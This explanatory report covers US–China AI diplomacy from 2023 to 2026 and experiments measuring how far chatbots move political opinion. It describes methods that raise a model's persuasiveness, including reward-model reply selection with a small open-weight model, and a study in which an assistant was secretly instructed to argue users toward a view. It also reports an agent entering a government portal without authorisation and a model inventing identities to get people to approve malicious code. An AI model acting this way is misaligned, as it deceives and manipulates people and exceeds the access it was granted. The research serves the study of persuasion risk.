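# US–China agreements to limit AI persuasion and its political use after a first AI treaty

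## What would be limited, and what the two governments have agreed so far

AI persuasion is the use of AI-generated conversation or content to change what people believe, prefer or do. Examples include a chatbot that argues with a voter about immigration and a fabricated video of a candidate that circulates in the week before a vote. Campaigns and governments have begun to use such tools for political ends. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, so an agreement between these two countries would cover more of the technology than one between any other pair. Could the two governments agree to limit how persuasive the models become or what political actors do with them, and could either check that the other was complying?

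As of early December 2026, the United States and China had no AI treaty and no agreement to limit AI persuasion or its political use. They had a government dialogue on AI and had agreed to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but neither government's written description of the dialogue or the channel mentions persuasion. A limit on persuasion would therefore probably have to come later and build on a first AI agreement.

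### Four things a limit could cover

A "limit on AI persuasion" can mean at least four quite different things, and they differ above all in whom the limit would bind.

Negotiators could try to limit models' persuasion capability, meaning how far a model can shift opinions under test conditions, regardless of who uses it. The two countries might, for example, require every developer to run a standard experiment before releasing a model. Volunteers would report their views on a political issue before and after discussing it with the model, and the developer would hold back any model that moved the average view by more than an agreed number of points. The rule would bind US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It would also have to deal with post-training, the further training that shapes a finished model for a purpose, because a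 customer could take a model that had passed the test and train it to persuade. Anyone could do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to download and modify.

A second possibility is to restrict each state's influence operations against the other's public, rather than the models themselves. An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion in another country, usually with its origin hidden. Chinese security services would promise not to run AI-written accounts that pose as American voters, and the Pentagon would promise not to run accounts that pose as Chinese citizens. The promise would bind governments, their militaries and intelligence agencies, and the contractors they hire. These parties are few, but they work in secret, so the difficulty would be attribution, which means establishing who is behind an operation. Dong Ting,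 a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects that future operations may aim more at machines than at people, which a ban on fake accounts would not cover. *Beyond Accusation* (Dong, 2026) gives the example of low-quality content online today that resurfaces years later in AI assistants' answers about Taiwan.

An agreement could also limit the use of AI persuasion in each country's own politics. A US Senate candidate might have a chatbot call undecided voters and argue with each of them, and a Chinese propaganda office might offer citizens a chatbot that defends a government policy. A rule against these practices would bind candidates, parties and consultants in the United States, and party and state bodies in China. The same rule would have very different effects, since thousands of private actors compete for votes in the United States and a single party governs China. Each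 government would also be giving a foreign rival some say over its own politics, which neither has shown any wish to do.

The last candidate for a limit is unlabelled AI content. A provenance label is a visible or machine-readable mark that identifies content as AI-made and names the tool that made it. If someone posted a realistic fake video of a Chinese coastguard ship ramming an American destroyer, and the tool had attached such a label, officials in both capitals could quickly recognise the fake. A labelling rule would bind the makers of image, video and text tools and the platforms that carry their output. It is the mildest of the four limits because it restricts only concealment. The rule would not limit how persuasive a chatbot could be, as long as the chatbot disclosed that it was one.

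### Treaty, executive agreement, political commitment

In the United States, the legal form of an international agreement determines who has to consent to it. A treaty, in the sense of the US Constitution, needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the president can conclude it without that vote, based on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. A political commitment is not legally binding, though a government that breaks one may damage its reputation or face retaliation.

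Arms control has examples of each. The Senate approved the New START treaty of 2010, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads. The memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963 took effect on signature, with no Senate vote. The American government regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. But legal force gives only limited protection against a change of mind. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, as its terms allowed.

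The form an agreement needs depends on what it limits. A president can order the military and the intelligence agencies to stop an influence operation, so a political commitment might be enough to restrict state use abroad, at least while that president is in office. Limiting how persuasive a private company's models may be, or how a candidate may canvass, would require a law from Congress, whatever the two leaders had signed. American courts would then decide whether that law violated the constitutional protection of speech.

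"First agreement" here means the initial US–China deal on AI risk, whatever form it takes. A follow-on agreement is a later one that uses the trust, institutions or inspection rights the first created. For instance, if the two governments staffed a hotline for AI accidents, a later agreement could have the same officials also consult on suspected fake videos. Without the hotline, negotiators would have to argue over the new task and a new office at the same time.

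### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trace the dialogue between the two governments to a meeting of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese government's summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, Yang Tao, then head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, chaired the session for China. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council chaired it for the United States. China also sent officials from its science, planning and industry ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content.

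The two delegations in Geneva issued no joint document. China reported that they had exchanged views on the risks of AI technology and on global governance, and it complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The White House reported that the US had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. "Misuse" might have covered disinformation, but the American statement did not specify, and China's summary did not mention these concerns. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

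Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their readouts, in matching terms. This one-sentence political commitment is the firmest agreement the two countries have made about AI. Neither side offered a way to check that the other keeps its word, and the commitment did not require either military to give up anything it had announced a plan to do. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva session with producing the Lima statement. If that is right, it is a small example of one round of talks leading to a later commitment. The article also reports that after Geneva the governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, until 2026.

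### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a new vision of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", meant to guide relations for three years and beyond. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with nearly the same phrase and adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity".

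The clearest official statement on AI came four days after the visit, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question. Guo said that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between the governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo named no topics, participants or date.

Only the American side gave details, and only in speech. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He described their purpose narrowly, as stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. China confirmed neither the purpose nor the timing. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of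 checking the brakes before setting off. *China-US launch AI dialogue* interprets these remarks as leaving room for a wider agenda. The difference matters for persuasion because a dialogue about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists gives the two states a common adversary without requiring either to discuss how it uses AI on the other's citizens.

### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue opened in September, about four months after Beijing rather than one or two. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The setting was unexpected, because diplomats and national security staff had led the Geneva talks, whereas AI was now being discussed alongside tariffs. The American delegation proposed an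 alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government released its own list of results. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh item. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which have almost the same wording but differ in a few significant places.

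| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
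| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems cleverer than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. China's own text uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is harmless in a dialogue where the two governments only exchange views. A binding agreement would have to define the term, and a definition limited to the most powerful systems could leave out the small, cheap models that a campaign might use to talk to voters.

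The two texts oblige the governments only to talk and open a line of communication. But both governments published the same commitment in writing, which makes it as strong as the Lima statement and stronger than anything that came out of Beijing in May. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole. It quoted Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who saw the working-level mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable.

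The two presidents' statements about AI differed more than their officials' written ones. Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summarized the contrast in its headline as Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, then wrote publicly that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control". Although a two-country agreement is not global governance in any ordinary sense, an administration with this view would probably find it easier to accept a promise about its own conduct than an inspector with access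 to American companies.

### The incident channel

The channel is the closest thing agreed in Washington to an institution on which a later agreement could build, but little about it is public. Stan noted that the White House did not define an "incident", and Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November neither government had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

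Bessent, who has given the fullest account of its purpose, says either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The typical incident would be an accident, and there were several in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* lists both cases among the events behind public concern before the summit.

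In the Anthropic case, an AI system deceived people to change what they did, which is persuasion of a sort, though its aim was not political. A government might well report a similar incident, because it would not have intended it and would have its own reasons to contain it. But a government responsible for an influence operation already knows about it and wants to keep it hidden, so a channel that depends on each side reporting its own incidents would give no warning of it. A fake video of unknown origin that makes each government suspect the other falls between these cases. This case is harder but more promising, because both governments would have a motive to ask and to answer.

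Journalists compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, as Dong had done three months before the summit. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one critical message from Nikita Khrushchev to John Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode, and the two governments set up the direct line in June 1963. They first used it formally in the Six-Day War of 1967. Dong argues that the hotline settled no disputes but on several occasions gave the leaders a few hours to avoid an irreversible decision. The analogy supports a channel for checking suspicious content in a crisis. It gives much less support to the idea that a channel could restrain persuasion itself, which may work slowly and without any crisis to set off an alert.

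### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent described the agenda of the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The two sides would exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent added that the need to engage in new areas of risk management would grow as the technology advanced, which leaves room for follow-on agreements. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the prepared remarks, in which Bessent described the coming meeting in Shenzhen as the occasion to advance the dialogue.

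Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The fullest official record is the Chinese state news agency's readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026). In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that the technology always remains under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's statement, not as something the two leaders agreed. It also reports that Trump called for closer cooperation on agricultural products, energy and "super intelligence". The readout uses the American term when reporting Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

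The two governments' only joint decision on future work was to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The action plan also appears in the English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese record mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue, although the September text had scheduled one for that month.

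A day later, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding that people must always have a part in "any military decisions" made by AI. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip. The Chinese readout contains nothing about military AI. Bessent's wording also changed during the interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported from Reuters. "Any military decisions" would cover even the choice of a single target. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a great deal of automation once the operation had begun. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

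China has not confirmed the agreement in writing, but that does not mean Bessent invented it. Leaders sometimes say things to each other that their staffs leave out of a readout, and his claim fits both the Lima statement and Xi's own language about human control. However, Bessent has given two versions of the agreement, and nobody outside the room can say which one the leaders had in mind. A promise about AI persuasion that was just as unconfirmed and ambiguous would be nearly useless, because the two governments would disagree about what they had promised before they even got to whether either had broken it.

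In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi spoke of human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

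### Disinformation, deepfakes and elections on the agenda

Disinformation, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio of real people) and elections do not appear in the eight outcomes of the Washington summit, the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Guo's statement after Beijing or the topics that Bessent announced for the dialogue. The closest terms are general ones, such as the "misuse" that American officials raised in Geneva and the "malicious use" that Xi mentioned in Washington. Either term could cover an influence operation, but neither government has publicly applied it to one.

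Dong, writing in June 2026 after years of observing these exchanges, reached the same finding. The agenda had grown over two years to include military AI, the risks of the most advanced models, biosecurity and cybersecurity, yet disinformation had "barely entered the conversation". Dong writes that when the subject does come up between the two countries, it is usually as an accusation. That helps to explain why they rarely discuss it. Terrorists with AI-designed weapons would threaten both countries, but a diplomat who raises covert propaganda is generally understood to be accusing the other side.

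Chinese scholars outside government have been more willing than officials to raise the subject, at least its technical parts. Around the time of the Beijing summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed deepfakes among the cross-border risks that the two countries should assess together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that they exchange methods for detecting deepfakes and tracing where content comes from, provided China did not have to submit to review frameworks defined by the United States alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarised these views, which are not government policy. The views suggest that Chinese resistance might be lowest on fabricated content, which both scholars discuss. Neither proposes a limit on what a government may say to foreigners or to its own citizens.

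Dong's three proposals (time to consult before responding to suspect content in a crisis, provenance labels that each country can read, and more authoritative material online) have the same scope. Dong says that stability has to come first and that truth is a separate matter, since either country can fall victim to a fake that neither made. On that reasoning, the two governments could cooperate on unlabelled content while each kept trying to persuade the other's public. The official agenda is similarly limited, with one exception. Bessent's planned exchange on testing models before release would give the two sides a place to compare measurements of persuasion capability, if they chose to treat it as a risk worth measuring.

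## Experiments on how far AI can move political opinion

If American and Chinese officials ever compared measurements of persuasion capability, they could start with the before-and-after test sketched earlier, which researchers have already tried on more than 100,000 people. Volunteers usually give their views on a scale from 0 to 100, and researchers randomly assign some of them to a control group, which chats about something harmless or does not chat at all. The effect is the difference in points between the two groups' averages afterwards. Because it is an average, an effect of ten points can mean that a few people changed sides and many did not move.

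### Nineteen models and 77,000 British volunteers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 policy positions, on subjects such as housing, immigration and national security. The researchers balanced the positions between left and right, and the model defended its assigned position. Participants could leave with a fixed fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

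The average combination of model and instructions moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Text alone can produce much of this effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some participants a 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which moved them by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people about three points more. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

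*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with tailored and interactive messages on controversial American issues. Neither the tailored nor the interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than the generic one. A gap of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample, so this result may be compatible with the finding that conversation helps.

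### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a paper in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion about candidates rather than policies. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot advocating for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They instructed the chatbot to stay polite and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

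*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue, reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about two to three points on a 100-point scale in the American experiment. Roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. The chatbots moved opponents more than supporters. Trump supporters shifted almost four points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to ten, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). A separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit effects. David Rand, a senior author on both the Nature and the Science papers, said that about one in 25 respondents in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported changing how they intended to vote (News Central TV's *AI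 Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*).

The differences between these contests fit a familiar pattern in which people change their minds least about matters they have already settled. Almost all Americans had an opinion of Trump by the autumn of 2024, while many presumably had none about psychedelics. If that explains the differences, Washington and Beijing have less to fear from each other's chatbots in a presidential race than on questions where few voters hold a firm view, such as a port contract or a tariff schedule.

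### Against political advertising

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and judge the chatbots' effect to be larger than that of the average advertisement. The comparison is loose because the chatbot experiments measured shifts on a preference scale among paid volunteers, while the advertising figure is for votes by people who only half watch commercials.

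*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a tighter comparison by testing video and chatbots in one experiment. In August 2025, some Americans watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the same proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points over a control group, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots' effect was therefore about one and a half times the video's, rather than ten times, and the conversations took far more of people's time, typically running to seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. Both effects are large by the standards of real campaign advertising, which suggests that the survey setting inflates every form of persuasion.

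The cost of persuading a voter may be a better measure than the size of the effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier paper from the same Yale group, estimates that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by chatbot, against $100 by traditional methods. The estimate comes from a simulation that accounts for the need to find willing listeners. A saving of that size is useful but would hardly transform campaigning, although the estimate predates the models of late 2025 and 2026.

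### What makes a model more persuasive

The British experiment was large enough for Hackenburg and colleagues to vary one feature at a time and measure how much each affected the result.

| Lever | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-weight models | With and without a second model that picks the replies | 2.3 |
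| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | The same | 0.6 |
| Prompting | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal data | With and without information about the listener | 0.4 |

Size here means the total compute used to train a model. Larger models tended to be more persuasive, but post-training could easily outweigh size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok-3, which probably took about five and twelve times as much compute to train, respectively. The two versions of GPT-4o came from base models of about the same size, so OpenAI's post-training between the releases probably accounts for the 3.5-point difference between them. A model can therefore become markedly more persuasive without a large new training run that a foreign inspector might notice.

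Using personal data made messages surprisingly little more persuasive, given how much the public worries about messages tailored to one person's psychology. The researchers tried three methods, which between them used participants' stated opinions, their age and gender, and their party, and none added more than a point. Some respected techniques of human persuasion worked less well than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experience.

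Most of the methods that made models more persuasive also increased the number of factual claims, true or false, that they made in a conversation. When instructed to use evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The researchers estimated that the number of claims per conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models.

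However, when Chen and colleagues gave the same instruction to use information to four newer models in November 2025, it made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. On their central estimates, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four under the plain instruction and the least persuasive under the instruction to use information. If an agreement capped persuasion capability using a standard test, a developer that could choose the instructions could make the same model pass or fail. The two governments would therefore have to agree on a set of instructions and count the highest score.

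### How far a small open-weight model got

A cap on the largest models would be comparatively easy to write, since few companies can build them. Whether it would work depends on what a small model can do after someone adapts it for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model small enough to run on a good laptop.

The researchers first collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and recorded how far each participant's opinion shifted. They used this data to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At every turn of a new conversation, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama's effect from about six points to about nine, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50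 times as much compute to train. Training Llama to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference.

A rule that applied only to models of GPT-4o's size and above would not have covered this Llama-based persuader. However, its reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers adapted through OpenAI's commercial service, so OpenAI could have refused them. That obstacle is probably much smaller in 2026, because anyone can download open-weight models, many of them Chinese, that are considerably stronger than GPT-4o was, and train one to choose the replies. The method also left Llama's own parameters unchanged, so a ban on retraining models for persuasion might not cover it unless the drafters had anticipated this.

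The small model was less persuasive than the best models of 2026, which moved British volunteers by about 14 points in a later experiment. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from different studies and sets of issues. But it suggests that a limit on large models could cut the maximum shift by a third and still leave a campaign consultant or a minor intelligence service able to move opinion by around nine points.

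### Accuracy

Professional fact-checkers and an AI model with web search examined 466,769 claims from the British conversations and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The March 2025 GPT-4o was most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence, but 62 per cent of its claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78 per cent under others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most successful features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

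The evidence suggests that the falsehoods are not what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to keep producing claims uses up the well-supported ones and continues with weaker ones.

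A ban on false statements would therefore leave AI with most of its persuasive power. It would also be politically difficult in the United States. According to Vargiu and Nai, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots made substantially more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, across countries and models, although all the chatbots had instructions to be truthful. Republicans would probably see an accuracy rule as directed against their side, whoever checked the facts.

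### Newer models against skilled humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far, which compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The 56 debaters among them included four world champions. They chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political subject, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the AI models by about 14 on average. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as high as the AI average.

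Speed seems to account for the advantage. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models replied almost at once with nearly 300 words. When the researchers held a model to human length and pace, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had by then received coaching. This points to a kind of limit that does not depend on how capable the model is. Any user could easily check whether a political chatbot followed a rule to write short messages at a human pace, although a covert operator would have no reason to obey it.

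The same team re-contacted participants five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims they had heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions as well as opinions. They asked British adults to sign real petitions, with their name and email address, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points over a control group. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects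 showed no correlation across conditions. Opinions changed mainly among people who had been unconvinced, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised.

Parties win elections by getting supporters to the polls as well as by converting opponents. A model that was unremarkable at changing minds but very good at turning out one side could therefore pass a treaty test that measured only changes of opinion. But signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, so the 19.7-point petition result is not a forecast of turnout.

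### Chinese models and Chinese participants

Chinese models have been part of this research from early on. Nine of the 13 models in the first of the British studies were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Lin and colleagues used a DeepSeek model among others. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared one model from each country in a survey experiment about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread) and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. Even the DeepSeek effect was very large by the standards of this research.

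*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) offers weaker evidence because its "voter" was an AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly every model tested persuaded the simulated voter more than half the time, and DeepSeek-V3 and the fairly small Qwen3-32b were among the most successful. A simulated voter doesn't lose interest or leave the conversation as a person might, so its changes of mind are only indirect evidence about people.

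The human volunteers in these experiments lived in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably object that results from competitive elections are weak evidence of how citizens in China would respond to a foreign or domestic chatbot. A joint study with participants in both countries would be a modest task for the new AI dialogue and would commit neither side to a limit.

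### The dispute over effects outside the laboratory

Sceptics accept most of these measurements but doubt that they apply to real politics. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to attend to one argument for ten minutes, with nobody arguing the other side. In ordinary life, voters have little interest in such a conversation, forget much of it, and hear rival messages all day. In their British study, Hackenburg and colleagues themselves called this lack of interest a "critical bottleneck".

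Velez and colleagues tested the objection in the field. They built an AI assistant with the usual features, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving users four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them. For the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026, one group had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

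The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 of a standard deviation, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers then treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The covert assistant shifted about one vote in a hundred, too few to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, and the open conversation shifted 21 in a hundred.

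The covert assistant's main problem was a lack of opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But this was not the only problem, since users who heard more of the arguments were no more persuaded than those who heard fewer. A typical mention was 54 words long, in a conversation about something else, while the open conversation devoted 212 words to the subject. Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

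These results are evidence against the theory that a company could quietly steer an electorate through a popular chatbot. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions. To verify an agreement, American researchers could test DeepSeek's public chatbot this way, and Chinese researchers could test an American one, without access to either company. If a company targeted only certain users, however, the researchers would need test accounts that resembled those users.

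The sceptics' case also has weaknesses. The British volunteers could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, but the average participant stayed for seven, so payment alone did not hold their attention. Effects fade, but a campaign can talk to people in the last week, when they have little time to forget. Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment during a presidential campaign, and a third of the effect remained after a month, presumably despite many rival messages from ordinary campaigning. A foreign influence operation on a minor issue might meet no organised opposition.

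The field experiment also tested a deliberately restrained method, in which the assistant had no post-training for persuasion and mentioned basic income at most once in a relevant conversation. A candidate's own chatbot can argue openly and at length with anyone who agrees to talk, which is much closer to the survey condition, where the effect was large. It is unclear how many people would agree. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, were about elections or voting.

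### From points to votes

This example uses the measurements of Velez and colleagues, and its other numbers are assumptions. Suppose that five million people will vote on a ballot proposal, and that the Yes campaign can text two million of them who do not yet support it, inviting them to chat with an AI advocate. Of those who hold a full conversation, 21 in 100 change to Yes, as in the survey experiment. If they talk to it a month before the vote, 40 per cent of the effect remains on polling day, in line with the British follow-up. Suppose also that the No campaign's messages cancel half of what is left.

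| Share of the two million who hold a full conversation | Full conversations | Votes gained if people vote the next day | Votes gained after a month | After rival messages as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 40,000 | 8,400 | 3,360 | 1,680 |
| 10 per cent | 200,000 | 42,000 | 16,800 | 8,400 |
| 20 per cent | 400,000 | 84,000 | 33,600 | 16,800 |

Each convert from No to Yes changes the gap between the sides by two votes. In the least favourable case, the campaign narrows the gap by 3,360 votes, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would matter only in an extremely close contest. In the most favourable case, it narrows the gap by 168,000 votes, or more than three points, and many contests are closer than that. Both cases assume an equally persuasive model. If a treaty forced the campaign to use a model half as persuasive, every number in the table would halve, whereas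 raising participation from 2 to 20 per cent multiplies the result by ten.

The 21-point figure may also overstate what a Yes campaign could achieve. It is an average across people whom the chatbot pushed in either direction, and on the study's broader scale, opponents of basic income moved only about half as far as supporters did.

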